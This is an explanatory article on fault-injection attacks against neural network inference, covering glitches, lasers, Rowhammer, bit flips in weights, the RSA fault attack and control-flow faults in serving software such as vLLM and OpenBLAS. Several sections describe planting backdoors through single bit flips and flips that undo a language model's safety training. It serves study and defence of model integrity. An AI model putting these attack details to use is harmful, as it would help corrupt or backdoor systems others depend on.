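# Fault injection into neural network inference, and cryptographic integrity checks on model weights and control flow

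## What is a fault attack, and which parts of a running model could it reach?

A fault attack makes a computer's hardware misbehave so that a correct program does something its programmers never wrote. The attacker may flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, or briefly disturb a chip so that it skips a single instruction. Security engineers call deliberately causing such errors fault injection. They first studied it on smartcards and other small devices that hold secret keys. More recently, researchers have tried it on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many learned numbers called weights, and on the servers that run them. These attacks happen during inference, when a trained network turns an input into an output.

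Engineers knew about hardware errors long before anyone exploited them. In the 1970s they noticed that radioactive particles caused errors in chips, as Bar-El, Choukri and colleagues (2004) recount in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Guide to Fault Attacks*, and the aerospace industry's worries about its electronics prompted much of the early research. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, mention a voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes after a cosmic ray struck it. One flipped bit in a binary counter can add exactly that number, which is 2^12. Engineers call it silent data corruption when such an error changes a result without raising an alarm.

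### How a fault differs from a bug

A software bug is a mistake in the program, so every copy contains it, the same conditions trigger it again, and a corrected version removes it. A fault changes the copy in memory or a signal inside the processor, and it can occur even when the source code has no bugs and the file on disk is intact. Reviewing and patching the code therefore doesn't remove the cause.

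Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, describe three kinds of fault that produce wrong results. Latent faults are undiscovered flaws in hardware or software, such as the division error in an early Intel processor. Transient faults are caused at random by power disturbances, heat or static electricity. Induced faults are caused on purpose by an adversary. A transient fault and an induced one can leave identical traces, so a mechanism that catches accidents may also catch some attacks. The odds of catching them differ, though, because accidental faults can occur anywhere, while an attacker can choose a target and try again after a failure.

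### Ways to cause a fault, and the access each needs

A processor keeps its current state in flip-flops, small circuits that hold one bit each. Between clock ticks, the surrounding logic computes the next state, which the flip-flops store at the next tick. Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999), in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, explain that if a tick comes too early, some flip-flops sample their input before the new value has arrived and store a wrong one. A clock glitch produces that early tick. A voltage glitch briefly reduces the logic's power supply, so the new value arrives late instead. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which the two methods produced identical faults. An electromagnetic pulse from a coil held near the chip disturbs one region of it, while a laser acts directly on chosen transistors.

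| Method | Access the attacker needs | Area affected | Equipment cost, as Liu and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Physical control of the power supply | Whole chip | $50 to $600 |
| Clock glitch | Physical control of the clock signal | Whole chip | $50 to $600 |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A probe close to the chip | One region | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
| Laser | A chip with its packaging opened | Down to single bits | $500 to over $50,000 |
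| Rowhammer | Software running on the same machine | Bits in nearby memory rows | No estimate |

*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), an evaluation of a security-oriented processor design, adds two more physical methods, heating or cooling a device beyond its limits and aiming focused beams of charged atoms at it. Success rates are harder to compare than prices. Liu and colleagues give about 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers, but each figure comes from a single experiment. Their survey also describes precisely timed clock glitches that worked every time on a target the experimenters had already studied well, so preparation seems to matter at least as much as the method.

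All the physical methods suit an attacker who holds the device, such as a subscriber with a pay-TV card or the owner of a games console. Few people can put a probe next to a processor in a guarded data centre. Rowhammer needs only software, so it is the method of most interest for a hosted model.

Rowhammer flips bits in DRAM, a computer's ordinary main memory. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *JITterFlip*, each DRAM cell stores one bit as an electrical charge, which leaks away, so the memory must refresh it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Very frequent access to one row of cells speeds up the leakage in physically nearby rows. If a cell there loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit flips, although the attacker's program has neither read nor written it. Researchers published the effect in 2014, and Liu and colleagues report that as few as 139,000 reads sufficed.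 Bits can flip this way even if the operating system perfectly prevents programs from accessing each other's memory, because that protection only restricts which addresses a program can access and doesn't prevent electrical disturbance between rows.

The method is also difficult to carry out, because the attacker must run code on the same physical machine as the victim, the memory chips must be susceptible, and the few cells that flip must happen to hold something that matters. Error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory repair or detect a small number of flips, makes it harder still. GPU (graphics processor) memory can be a target as well as main memory. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) lists several demonstrations on GPU memory, including one on a GPU with ECC enabled.

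*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists Rowhammer among eleven main types of attack on AI systems. It notes that Rowhammer can corrupt either a model's parameters or the code that is executing, and that MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, had no entry for it. The guide says the attacker needs "access to physical memory". This could mislead, because a Rowhammer attacker needs to run software on the machine whose chips hold the model, but does not need to open the case.

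### A signature that gives away its key

The founding result of the field concerns RSA, a public-key system that much of the internet has used to sign messages. The signer picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N along with a number e. The signature on a message x is S = x^d mod N, where d is the secret key. Anyone can verify the signature by checking that S^e mod N equals x. Someone who could factor N could also work out d, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two large primes on an ordinary computer.

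Most implementations compute the signature once modulo p and once modulo q, then combine the two halves using the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes signing about four times faster. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1997), in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults*, showed that an error in this computation can expose the private key. Suppose an error corrupts the half modulo p but not the half modulo q. The faulty signature S′ is then still correct modulo q, so x − S′^e is divisible by q but not by p. The greatest common divisor of x − S′^e and N is therefore q, from which the attacker can compute the private key. This version of the attack, an improvement by the mathematician Arjen Lenstra, needs only one faulty signature on a known message.

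A small example uses p = 5 and q = 11, so N = 55, with e = 3 and d = 27. For the message x = 2, the two halves are 3 (modulo 5) and 7 (modulo 11). They combine to the signature 18, which verifies because 18^3 mod 55 = 2. If a fault flips one bit in the first half, changing 3 (binary 011) to 1 (binary 001), the combined signature becomes 51. Verification then gives 46 instead of 2. The difference is 44, and the greatest common divisor of 44 and 55 is 11, one of the secret primes.

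The type and number of errors don't matter, as long as they affect only one half of the computation. Without the shortcut, Boneh and colleagues needed about 1,000 faulty signatures for a 1,024-bit key. In 2001 they still described the attacks as theoretical and knew of no published physical experiment. The simplest remedy they proposed was for the device to verify each value before releasing it, which is easy for RSA because the system includes a verification formula.

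### An instruction that never runs

The other founding case was pay-TV piracy. *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) describes glitches that made pay-TV smartcards execute wrong instructions, and credits the technique to the pay-TV hacking community, which had known of it for at least a year. Attackers often targeted the instruction that stops the program when a password or cryptographic response fails its check. If a glitch suppresses that instruction, the program continues as though the check had succeeded. This can work even when the cryptography is excellent and the key stays secret, because the attacker has prevented, in Kömmerling and Kuhn's words, "the execution of the code that detects" the failure.

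After later laboratory work, it became standard to assume that a fault can make a processor skip an instruction. Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014), in *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks*, collect reports of skips caused by clock glitches, voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, on processors from simple 8-bit controllers to 32-bit ARM designs. They treat a skip as a special case of replacement, in which the fault turns an instruction into another that happens to do nothing useful. Controlling exactly which instruction replaces the original is much harder than causing a skip, and they knew of no practical attack that relied on it.

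The RSA case is a data fault, because the program runs every instruction in the right order but on a wrong number. The smartcard case is a control-flow fault, because the glitch changes the order in which the program's instructions run, including the branches it takes. Anderson and Kuhn argued that instruction faults were both easier to cause and more informative than data faults. They thought a random flip in a card's stored data was more likely to crash the processor or give a useless error than to produce the one-bit errors that some attacks on ciphers assumed. They made an exception for RSA, where almost any disturbance during the long calculation is enough for the attack to work.

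The division depends on a fault's effect, not on where it strikes. Instructions are stored in memory as bits, so a flip there can change a program's path for as long as the damaged copy stays in use. A flipped bit in a loop counter starts as a data fault but can make the loop end too soon. The distinction matters for neural networks because defences that check numbers catch different faults from defences that check the path of execution.

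### One request through a language-model server

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The open-source software vLLM is a good example of a server for these models. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains step by step how its code worked as of August 2025.

The server loads the weights into GPU memory before any request arrives, and they remain unchanged there. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, describes a model with 13 billion parameters on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. The weights take about 65% of the memory, the KV cache takes close to 30%, and short-lived intermediate results and other data share the rest.

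A user's prompt first reaches the host, the ordinary processor that controls the GPU. Serving software on the host splits the text into tokens, queues the request, and decides at each step which requests to run. It copies the inputs to the GPU and launches GPU kernels, programs that each carry out one piece of the work, such as a matrix multiplication. Servers increasingly compile these operations while running and keep several compiled versions. *JITterFlip* (Wang et al.) describes how the host checks conditions such as the number of requests in the batch, then reuses a stored version, compiles a new one, or falls back on a slower general path. To save time, the host can also replay a recorded sequence of GPU work. The GPU does nearly all the arithmetic, but code in the host's memory determines which operations it runs.

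On the GPU, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the results into proportions, and outputs an average of the values weighted by those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, the cache takes 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for a single request.

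Requests grow at unpredictable rates, so vLLM splits the cache into blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and puts each block wherever there is room. A block table records where each one is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with four tokens per block. Request A has seven tokens in physical blocks 3 and 7, and request B has five tokens in blocks 1 and 5. To find A's sixth token, the GPU looks up the second entry in A's table, which is 7, and goes to the second slot of block 7. If a fault changed that entry to 5, the GPU would read from B's block instead, even though the stored keys and values hadn't changed.

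At the end of the pass, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks a token according to the user's settings. That token becomes input for the next step, so an error that changes it can affect everything that follows. The cycle repeats until the model emits an end marker or the request reaches a limit. The server converts the tokens to text and returns it.

| Part | Where it usually sits | How long it lasts | Kind |
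|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPU memory | While the server runs | Data |
| KV cache contents | GPU memory | One request, or longer if others reuse the same opening text | Data |
| Prompt and output tokens | Host and GPU memory | One request | Data |
| Serving software | Host memory | While the server runs | Code |
| GPU kernels | GPU memory | Until the server unloads or replaces them | Code |
| Block table | Host memory, GPU memory or both | Changes as requests grow and finish | Bookkeeping |
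| Request queue and compilation conditions | Host memory | Changes as requests arrive | Bookkeeping |

Bookkeeping should be its own category. The processor handles it like any other data, but the model's arithmetic never uses it as a quantity, only to determine which data or code comes next. Its location can also change between releases. According to Wang and colleagues in *BlockJack*, an older component of vLLM kept the block table in host memory and copied the active rows to the GPU before each pass, while the newer one keeps the table in GPU memory when it runs on a GPU. The upgrade would therefore change what an attacker who can disturb only host memory could target.

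How far a fault spreads also depends on which part of the model it hits. A flipped weight stays in place for every later request until someone reloads the model. A flipped value in the KV cache affects only the requests that read that block.

### The vocabulary of checking

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns an input of any practical length into 256 bits, and changing even one bit of the input in practice changes the hash. Someone who records the hash of a weight file can later recompute it to check whether the file has changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who can replace both the file and the recorded hash would go unnoticed.

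A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key. Only someone who holds the key can produce a valid code, and the checker needs the same key. With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, as in the RSA example. In practice, the signer signs a hash of the message.

All three protect only the bytes that went into them, and only at the moment of checking. Gordic explains that vLLM, for example, recognises prompts that begin alike by computing a hash for each full block of tokens, optionally with SHA-256. The hash covers the tokens but not the keys and values the GPU computed from them, so a flipped bit in the cached keys or values would leave it unchanged. Weights are easier to check because they stay fixed and their correct fingerprint is known in advance. The KV cache and the block table change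 as the server runs, so no list of correct values exists beforehand.

A fingerprint of the stored instructions does not show which of them the processor executed. A control-flow graph maps a program's blocks of code and every permitted jump between them. Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts a running program to those jumps. In the smartcard example, the graph contains paths from the check to both "accept" and "stop". A glitch that sends the program to "accept" after a failed check follows a permitted path, so the graph alone would not reveal the glitch.

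Every protection also depends on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that it assumes to be sound. For a hash check on weights, that includes the processor that computes the hash, the storage that holds the reference value, and the instruction that compares the two. A fault attack could break this assumption by making the processor skip the comparison, as pay-TV hackers learned to do with similar checks.

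How much the threat matters for deployed neural networks therefore depends on two things. The first is whether the attack's assumptions, such as shared machines and susceptible memory, hold for these models. The second is which of the weights, code, bookkeeping and execution path a check would have to cover to show that a model ran the computation its operator intended.

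## What happens when bits of a model's weights are flipped?

Most single-bit flips in a network's weights have no measurable effect, but a few leave the model no better than guessing. For a long time researchers expected only harmless flips, because networks keep working after engineers delete many of their weights or add noise to them. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters that lost no more than 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of them. A network's parameters are its weights plus a smaller number of other learned values, such as biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. Whether a flip does harm depends mostly on how the computer stores the weight.

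### One dangerous bit in thirty-two

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and works like scientific notation in base two. If E is the exponent field read as an integer and f is the fraction, the value is ±1.f × 2^(E − 127). For 0.5, which is 1.0 × 2^−1, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes E to 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

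| Bit that flips | What 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Flipping the top exponent bit is the only single flip that takes 0.5 above 1. The same flip greatly enlarges most trained weights, because they lie between −1 and 1, and every number smaller than 2 in size has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Between 1 and 2, the flip fills the exponent field with ones, a pattern that the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number", the marker for an undefined result. The number 1.5 therefore becomes "not a number", although *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as 3.1 × 10^38.

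Hong and colleagues measured the effect of such flips by altering stored numbers in software. They tested 19 image classifiers with between about 22,000 and 138 million parameters. In eight small models that recognise handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter. In the largest models, they sampled 20,000 parameters and flipped only the top exponent bit, because testing one of these models exhaustively would have taken about 942 days. They called a parameter vulnerable if a single flip in it could make the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In all but one of the models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, and most models had at least one parameter where a flip removed over 90% of the accuracy.

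In the five models where flip directions were compared, every damaging flip changed a 0 to a 1. Changing a 1 to a 0 in the exponent can only shrink a weight, and it has little effect on the network when one small weight becomes nearly zero.

Random flips are mostly harmless even though half the parameters are vulnerable, because a vulnerable parameter usually has only one dangerous bit among its 32. In VGG16, the classifier with 138 million parameters, 42.1% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable, so flipping a random bit would do serious damage about 42.1% / 32 = 1.3% of the time.

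### How an extreme value spreads

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. Suppose a neuron has inputs 0.2 and 0.4 and weights 0.5 and 0.25. Its sum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If a bit flip changes the first weight to 1.7 × 10^38, the first product becomes about 3.4 × 10^37. Adding the second product changes nothing, because a 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven significant digits. In the next layer, this output dominates the sum of every neuron that receives it. After a few layers, the scores for the possible answers can be enormous, infinite or undefined, and the input image hardly affects them.

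Some of these values don't spread through the network, because most of the classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces every negative sum with zero. If a flip makes a negative weight hugely negative, the neuron's sum usually falls below zero and ReLU outputs zero. Hong and colleagues tested this explanation on a small digit classifier. When they used a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. With a variant that caps every output at 6, it fell to 1.4%. But a cap can also reduce normal accuracy. Adding one to AlexNet, a larger classifier trained without one, lowered its accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%.

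Dropout and batch normalization, two common training techniques that keep weights small, barely helped. This makes sense because the flip multiplies a weight by 2^128, so even a weight half the size ends up enormous.

### What 8-bit weights change

To save memory and time, engineers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight as a small integer to be multiplied by a shared scale factor. In the usual 8-bit format, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 3 is 00000011. Flipping its top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25. The error is large, but the new weight is still within the format's range, and it affects one product in a sum that may have hundreds.

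When Hong and colleagues quantized a digit classifier with about 62,600 parameters to 8 bits, the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49% to zero. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) found that a single flip in quantized weights caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time, and that even 100 random flips in ResNet-20, a small classifier, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of bits are vulnerable. Its defence therefore keeps moving the model's data and code around in memory, so that an attacker's targeted flips land at random.

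Quantization therefore gives good protection against accidents. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip is a different problem.

### From simulated flips to real ones

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) published one of the first attacks of this kind in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*. They simulated the faults in software and assumed the attacker knew the whole network. Changing a single bias was enough to make the network give a wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

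Hong and colleagues then tested what Rowhammer could do to a 32-bit model if the attacker knew nothing about the model. They decided that results from their own memory chips would not generalise, so they simulated the attack using another team's measurements of 12 memory set-ups. The simulated attacker shared a machine with the model, VGG16, and could not control where flips landed within the victim program's memory. Hong and colleagues ran 25 trials for each set-up, with up to 300 attempts per trial. On average, the model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 15.6 of the 25 trials, but this number ranged from 1 to 24 depending on the set-up. Only 6 of the 300 trials crashed the program. The simulation favoured the attacker in one respect, because it excluded flips in memory belonging to other programs or to the operating system.

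That kind of blind attack relies on 32-bit weights. For 8-bit models, Rakin, He and Fan introduced a different attack in 2019, also in simulation. Their attacker uses knowledge of the weights and some test data to find a set of flips that together do great damage. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues reran this attack on four classifiers, three for images and one for spoken commands, assuming that every chosen bit would flip. It needed 6 to 19 flips to reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing. The paper also cites results for ResNet-20, where storing the weights as single bits raised the average number of flips needed from 28 to 541 but didn't make the attack impossible.

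Yao and colleagues, who included two of the same three researchers, produced the flips physically by using Rowhammer on a desktop computer with DDR3, an older generation of memory. They attacked 12 combinations of model and dataset, using between 2 and 24 flips for each. The models had 8-bit weights and between 270,000 and 138 million parameters. The accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, fell from 75.6% to 0.17% after 23 flips. Guessing among its 1,000 labels would give 0.1%. The attack on MobileNet-V2, a compact model designed for phones, took only two flips. After preparation, every attack took less than ten minutes.

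The attacker had to run a program on the same machine as the model, know all the weights, have read access to the weight file, and spend hours beforehand finding out which memory cells could flip. The memory was highly susceptible, with about 600,000 cells that could flip. When Yao and colleagues simulated less susceptible memory by keeping only one in a thousand of those cells, the attack failed on two of the four models they tried.

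Yao and colleagues also found that the damaged models put nearly every image in the same class rather than giving random answers. An operator could easily notice this. Protecting a short list of the worst bits didn't help much. In each of ten simulated rounds, they marked the most damaging bits as unflippable and searched again, and the attack kept finding other bits that worked about as well. A check on weights therefore has to cover more than a handful of sensitive ones.

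### Backdoors and unwanted flips

Some attackers flip bits to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner of an image. Other inputs still get normal answers. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign model that reads speed limits correctly until the trigger appears, and then takes every sign for a stop sign.

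Earlier methods of inserting backdoors into running models needed tens or hundreds of flips, which Li and colleagues considered infeasible. Their attack, OneFlip, needs one flip in a model with full-precision weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) describes an attack on quantized image classifiers that also needs only one. Its trigger worked on 98.9% of inputs on average, with no average loss of accuracy on normal inputs. In both attacks, the attacker has to know the weights to pick the right bit. Such success rates describe how the model behaves after the flip and don't include the chance of producing exactly that flip, and no others, in a real memory chip.

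Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, put that assumption to a physical test. They reran OneFlip with Rowhammer on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from different manufacturers, against ResNet-20 and a version of VGG16 that sorts small images into ten classes. Rowhammer usually flips other susceptible cells in the same area of memory along with the intended one, and in 32-bit weights a single unwanted flip can be ruinous. On ResNet-20 the attack worked well on the least susceptible module. On the most susceptible one, accuracy on normal images fell from 90.2% to 64.2%, and the trigger worked on only 66.7% of images. VGG16, which had an accuracy of 93.3% before the attack, suffered on all three:

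| Memory module | Memory pages with susceptible cells | Accuracy on normal images after OneFlip | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

A backdoor that lowers the model's accuracy by a fifth or more is no longer well hidden. Roy and colleagues argue that earlier attacks were unreliable for this reason, and that the success rates published for those attacks typically reflect one favourable outcome on one device. They were presenting a competing attack and tested only three modules, so their exact figures may not carry over to other machines. Still, the problem would affect any attack that needs one bit to flip and no others.

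The paper's own attack, ROBBIN, accounts for all the flips that a particular memory module produces. It reached a trigger success of about 90% on every module while keeping normal accuracy above 83%. The attacker must know the weights and must first have mapped the susceptible cells of that exact module. On the 8-bit models, the attack also took between 70 and 434 physical flips, compared with a single flip in the earlier papers. The success rates overstate the effect of the flips, because the trigger is large enough to confuse an undamaged model. With no flips, the trigger already produced the attacker's label on 49% of images for the 32-bit ResNet-20 and 62% for the 8-bit version.

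### Attacks without knowledge of the weights

Most of these attacks need the exact weights, but Abumandour and colleagues give a reason to doubt that keeping the weights secret is enough protection. To keep the arithmetic accurate, common software stores a small share of a quantized model's parameters at higher precision. These include the biases of image classifiers, often stored as 32-bit integers, and the normalization weights of language models, stored as floating-point numbers. Flipping one bit changes an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, but it can change a 32-bit integer by as many as 2^31, or about 2.1 billion. Each step is usually finer in the 32-bit integer, but the damage is no longer limited to 128 steps.

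In a simulated test on ResNet18, a classifier with 11.2 million parameters, a random bit flip in one of the higher-precision parameter groups lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median drop for a random flip in the 8-bit weights was zero. Abumandour and colleagues also measured the share of the network's intermediate values that changed by more than 10%. The median share was 54% for flips in the higher-precision parameters and 1% for flips in the quantized ones, which is consistent with an error spreading from layer to layer.

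Their attacker knows the model's architecture and runs a program on the same machine, but doesn't know any parameter values and has no test data. They tested six classifiers, five for images and one for spoken commands, with up to 23.5 million parameters, and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In simulations where every attempted flip succeeded, between 81.5% and 100% of runs reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. The median successful run needed 24 flips or fewer.

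This attack can also work on memory where few cells can be flipped. If only one cell in 100 million can flip, an attacker searching one gibibyte of memory has about a 0.26% chance of finding a suitable cell for one exact bit of the model. For 28 exact bits, the chance is practically zero. An attacker who can use any of thousands of bits has a much better chance. In simulations with flippable cells this rare, the new attack succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks never succeeded. These calculations assume that flippable cells are spread evenly and independently, which is only approximately true of real chips.

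The physical test used a server with DDR4 memory that had a built-in defence against Rowhammer. For five of the six classifiers, median accuracy fell to at most about 0.3 percentage points above guessing. The sixth, ResNet50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, where guessing gives 11.2%. The server's memory was much more susceptible to bit flips than the memory in the hardest simulations, with about 37 flippable bits per million in the part examined in detail.

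Secrecy is therefore a weaker defence than it seemed, at least against an attacker who only wants to break the model. An integrity check that leaves out biases would miss this attack. According to Abumandour and colleagues, most defences against parameter flips protect only the main weights, and the designers of one assumed that biases were too small a target for Rowhammer.

### Do the results hold for language models?

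Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with fewer than 140 million parameters, and a language model may have thousands of times as many. But a bit flip changes an individual weight in the same way. Many language models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that also has eight exponent bits, so the same flip again turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38. In float16, the other common 16-bit format, there are five exponent bits and 0.5 becomes 32,768, which is still far larger than any normal weight.

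Language models also rescale their intermediate values many times while computing an answer, but this doesn't undo the damage from an extreme value. One common method divides each list of values by its root mean square, the square root of the average of the squared values. This leaves the list (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. If a fault changes the last value to 1,000, the root mean square is about 500 and the list becomes (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 2). The last value is back to a normal size, but the other three are nearly zero, and most of the information they held is lost.

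The physical tests by Abumandour and colleagues are the most direct evidence that language models can fail in this way. Before the attack, their four models each answered between 56% and 63% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Afterward, the median score was 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Published work also reports that a few flips can undo a language model's safety training. Lin and colleagues studied flips in expert routing, the mechanism that sends each token to a few specialised parts of a network, in models with more than 15 billion parameters.

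Other results suggest that language models are harder to break. Abumandour and colleagues simulated up to 64 random flips across all parameters, and at most 12.5% of runs reduced a language model to guessing. Even when they targeted the sensitive parameters, the language models generally took more flips to break than the classifiers. The researchers attribute this to the floating-point format of those parameters, in which flips in the fraction bits do little harm. In the physical tests, about 125 to 130 flips landed in the targeted parameters of each language model every time it loaded, so the tests show that Rowhammer can break such a model but not that a few physical flips are enough.

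The largest model in the physical tests had only 3.8 billion parameters, and it was stored in a server's main memory. Operators usually keep the weights of large hosted models in GPU memory. Researchers have flipped bits there as well, but results for one kind of memory may not hold for the other. The tests also left out the KV cache. An operator who regularly tests a model would probably notice quickly if its score fell to the level of guessing, but a subtler change, such as a backdoor, could go unnoticed for longer. The physical evidence for backdoors still comes from image classifiers.

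## Can a fault redirect what a model-serving system executes?

Yes, researchers have used faults to change which instructions run on microcontrollers, in the numerical code underlying image classifiers, and in the software that serves language models. In most of these experiments the weights stayed intact, so checking the weights alone would not have detected the faults. The physical evidence for language models is still limited to two machines with desktop processors, one of which ran only a single small model.

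### Skipped instructions on microcontrollers

The experiments closest to the pay-TV glitch used small chips that run a whole network. In 2018, Breier and colleagues fired a laser at an 8-bit microcontroller and made it skip instructions in a network's activation functions. Each skip affects one neuron, which is rarely enough to change the network's answer. In simulations on a small digit classifier, they had to fault a large share of the neurons in the last hidden layer before half the answers were wrong. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) puts that share at up to 40%, while *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) puts it above 50%.

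Gaine and colleagues then showed that a single skip can do far more damage elsewhere in the program. Their network had 70,914 parameters and sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories on a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Without faults, it labelled 77 of 100 test images correctly. Its first layer looped through 32 filters, small grids of weights that detect simple features such as edges. When an electromagnetic pulse made the chip skip one instruction, the loop could end before all the filters had run. Leaving out almost half of them had little effect, perhaps because networks usually contain more filters than they need. Stopping at the first one reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing.

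When the loop ended that early, the chip also repeated its output for the previous image, because its memory still held that image's intermediate results and the later layers processed those instead. A device that recognises people could therefore admit an intruder straight after an authorised person. Clearing the memory between inferences prevents this.

Another fault interfered with the instruction that loads a bias, so the program used the wrong value. Changing one bias cut accuracy from 77% to between 26% and 41% with a laser, and to between 35% and 56% with electromagnetic pulses. One of these faults made the model answer "T-shirt" for about half of the images. In simulation, limiting the neuron's output restored the original accuracy. As in the 2018 work, faults in the activation function did less harm, reducing accuracy to 74% with the laser and 61% with the pulses.

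The laboratory conditions made the attack easier. The test program sent out a signal just before the target instruction, and the researchers used that signal to time each pulse. For the laser attacks, they also ran the chip at half speed.

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 entries for earlier work on physical faults in neural networks, nearly all on microcontrollers or other small devices. Six report skipped instructions, ten report changed data, and one gives no clear mechanism. According to the paper, none let the attacker freely choose the wrong answer. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) came close. It used a single clock glitch in the final step of a network running on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, and described the result as targeted misclassification. Hommes and colleagues object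 that the attacker chose which correct label to suppress but not which label would replace it.

Their own attack does let the attacker choose. The attacker first plants a backdoor in the model, for example by tampering with it before the device's maker installs it. The trigger is a pattern in the intermediate values that appears only when a physical fault disturbs the chip. Most backdoor detectors look for a trigger in the input, which contains none here, and the attack got past representative detectors on a Cortex-M4. Adapted detectors could counter it, but only with strong assumptions about which fault to expect. The attacker needs access to the model before deployment and to the device afterwards.

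### One flipped branch in a shared library

A glitch usually affects an instruction once, but a flipped bit in the stored instruction changes it every time it runs. Conditional branches implement a program's decisions by jumping to another part of the code if a condition holds. On the x86 processors in most servers, the code for "jump if equal" is 01110100 and the code for "jump if not equal" is 01110101. Flipping the last bit therefore leaves a valid program that jumps on the opposite condition.

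Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, used this property in an attack called FrameFlip. It targets OpenBLAS, a matrix arithmetic library that PyTorch, TensorFlow and other machine-learning software can use. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the model and knows which software the model uses, but doesn't know the model's architecture or weights. The machine's memory must be susceptible to Rowhammer, and the model must use the shared copy of the library instead of having its own copy built in.

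Li and colleagues tested ten combinations of network and dataset, all running on an ordinary processor with DDR4 memory. One flip reduced every model to the level of guessing or below. These are four of the ten:

| Task | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | ResNet-34 | 95.14% | 0.71% | 2.33% |
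| Small images, 10 classes | VGG-16 | 92.48% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Clothing, 10 classes | LeNet | 88.91% | 6.53% | 10.00% |

Scores can fall below random guessing because the damaged branch goes wrong in the same way every time. A model that gave every small image the same label would also score exactly 10%.

The same bit flips worked on most of the models because the models shared the library. Earlier attacks on weights needed a new set of bits for each model, and retraining could make those bits useless, whereas FrameFlip would survive retraining. The damage lasts until the system reboots and affects only the copy of the library in memory, so a check of the file on disk would pass.

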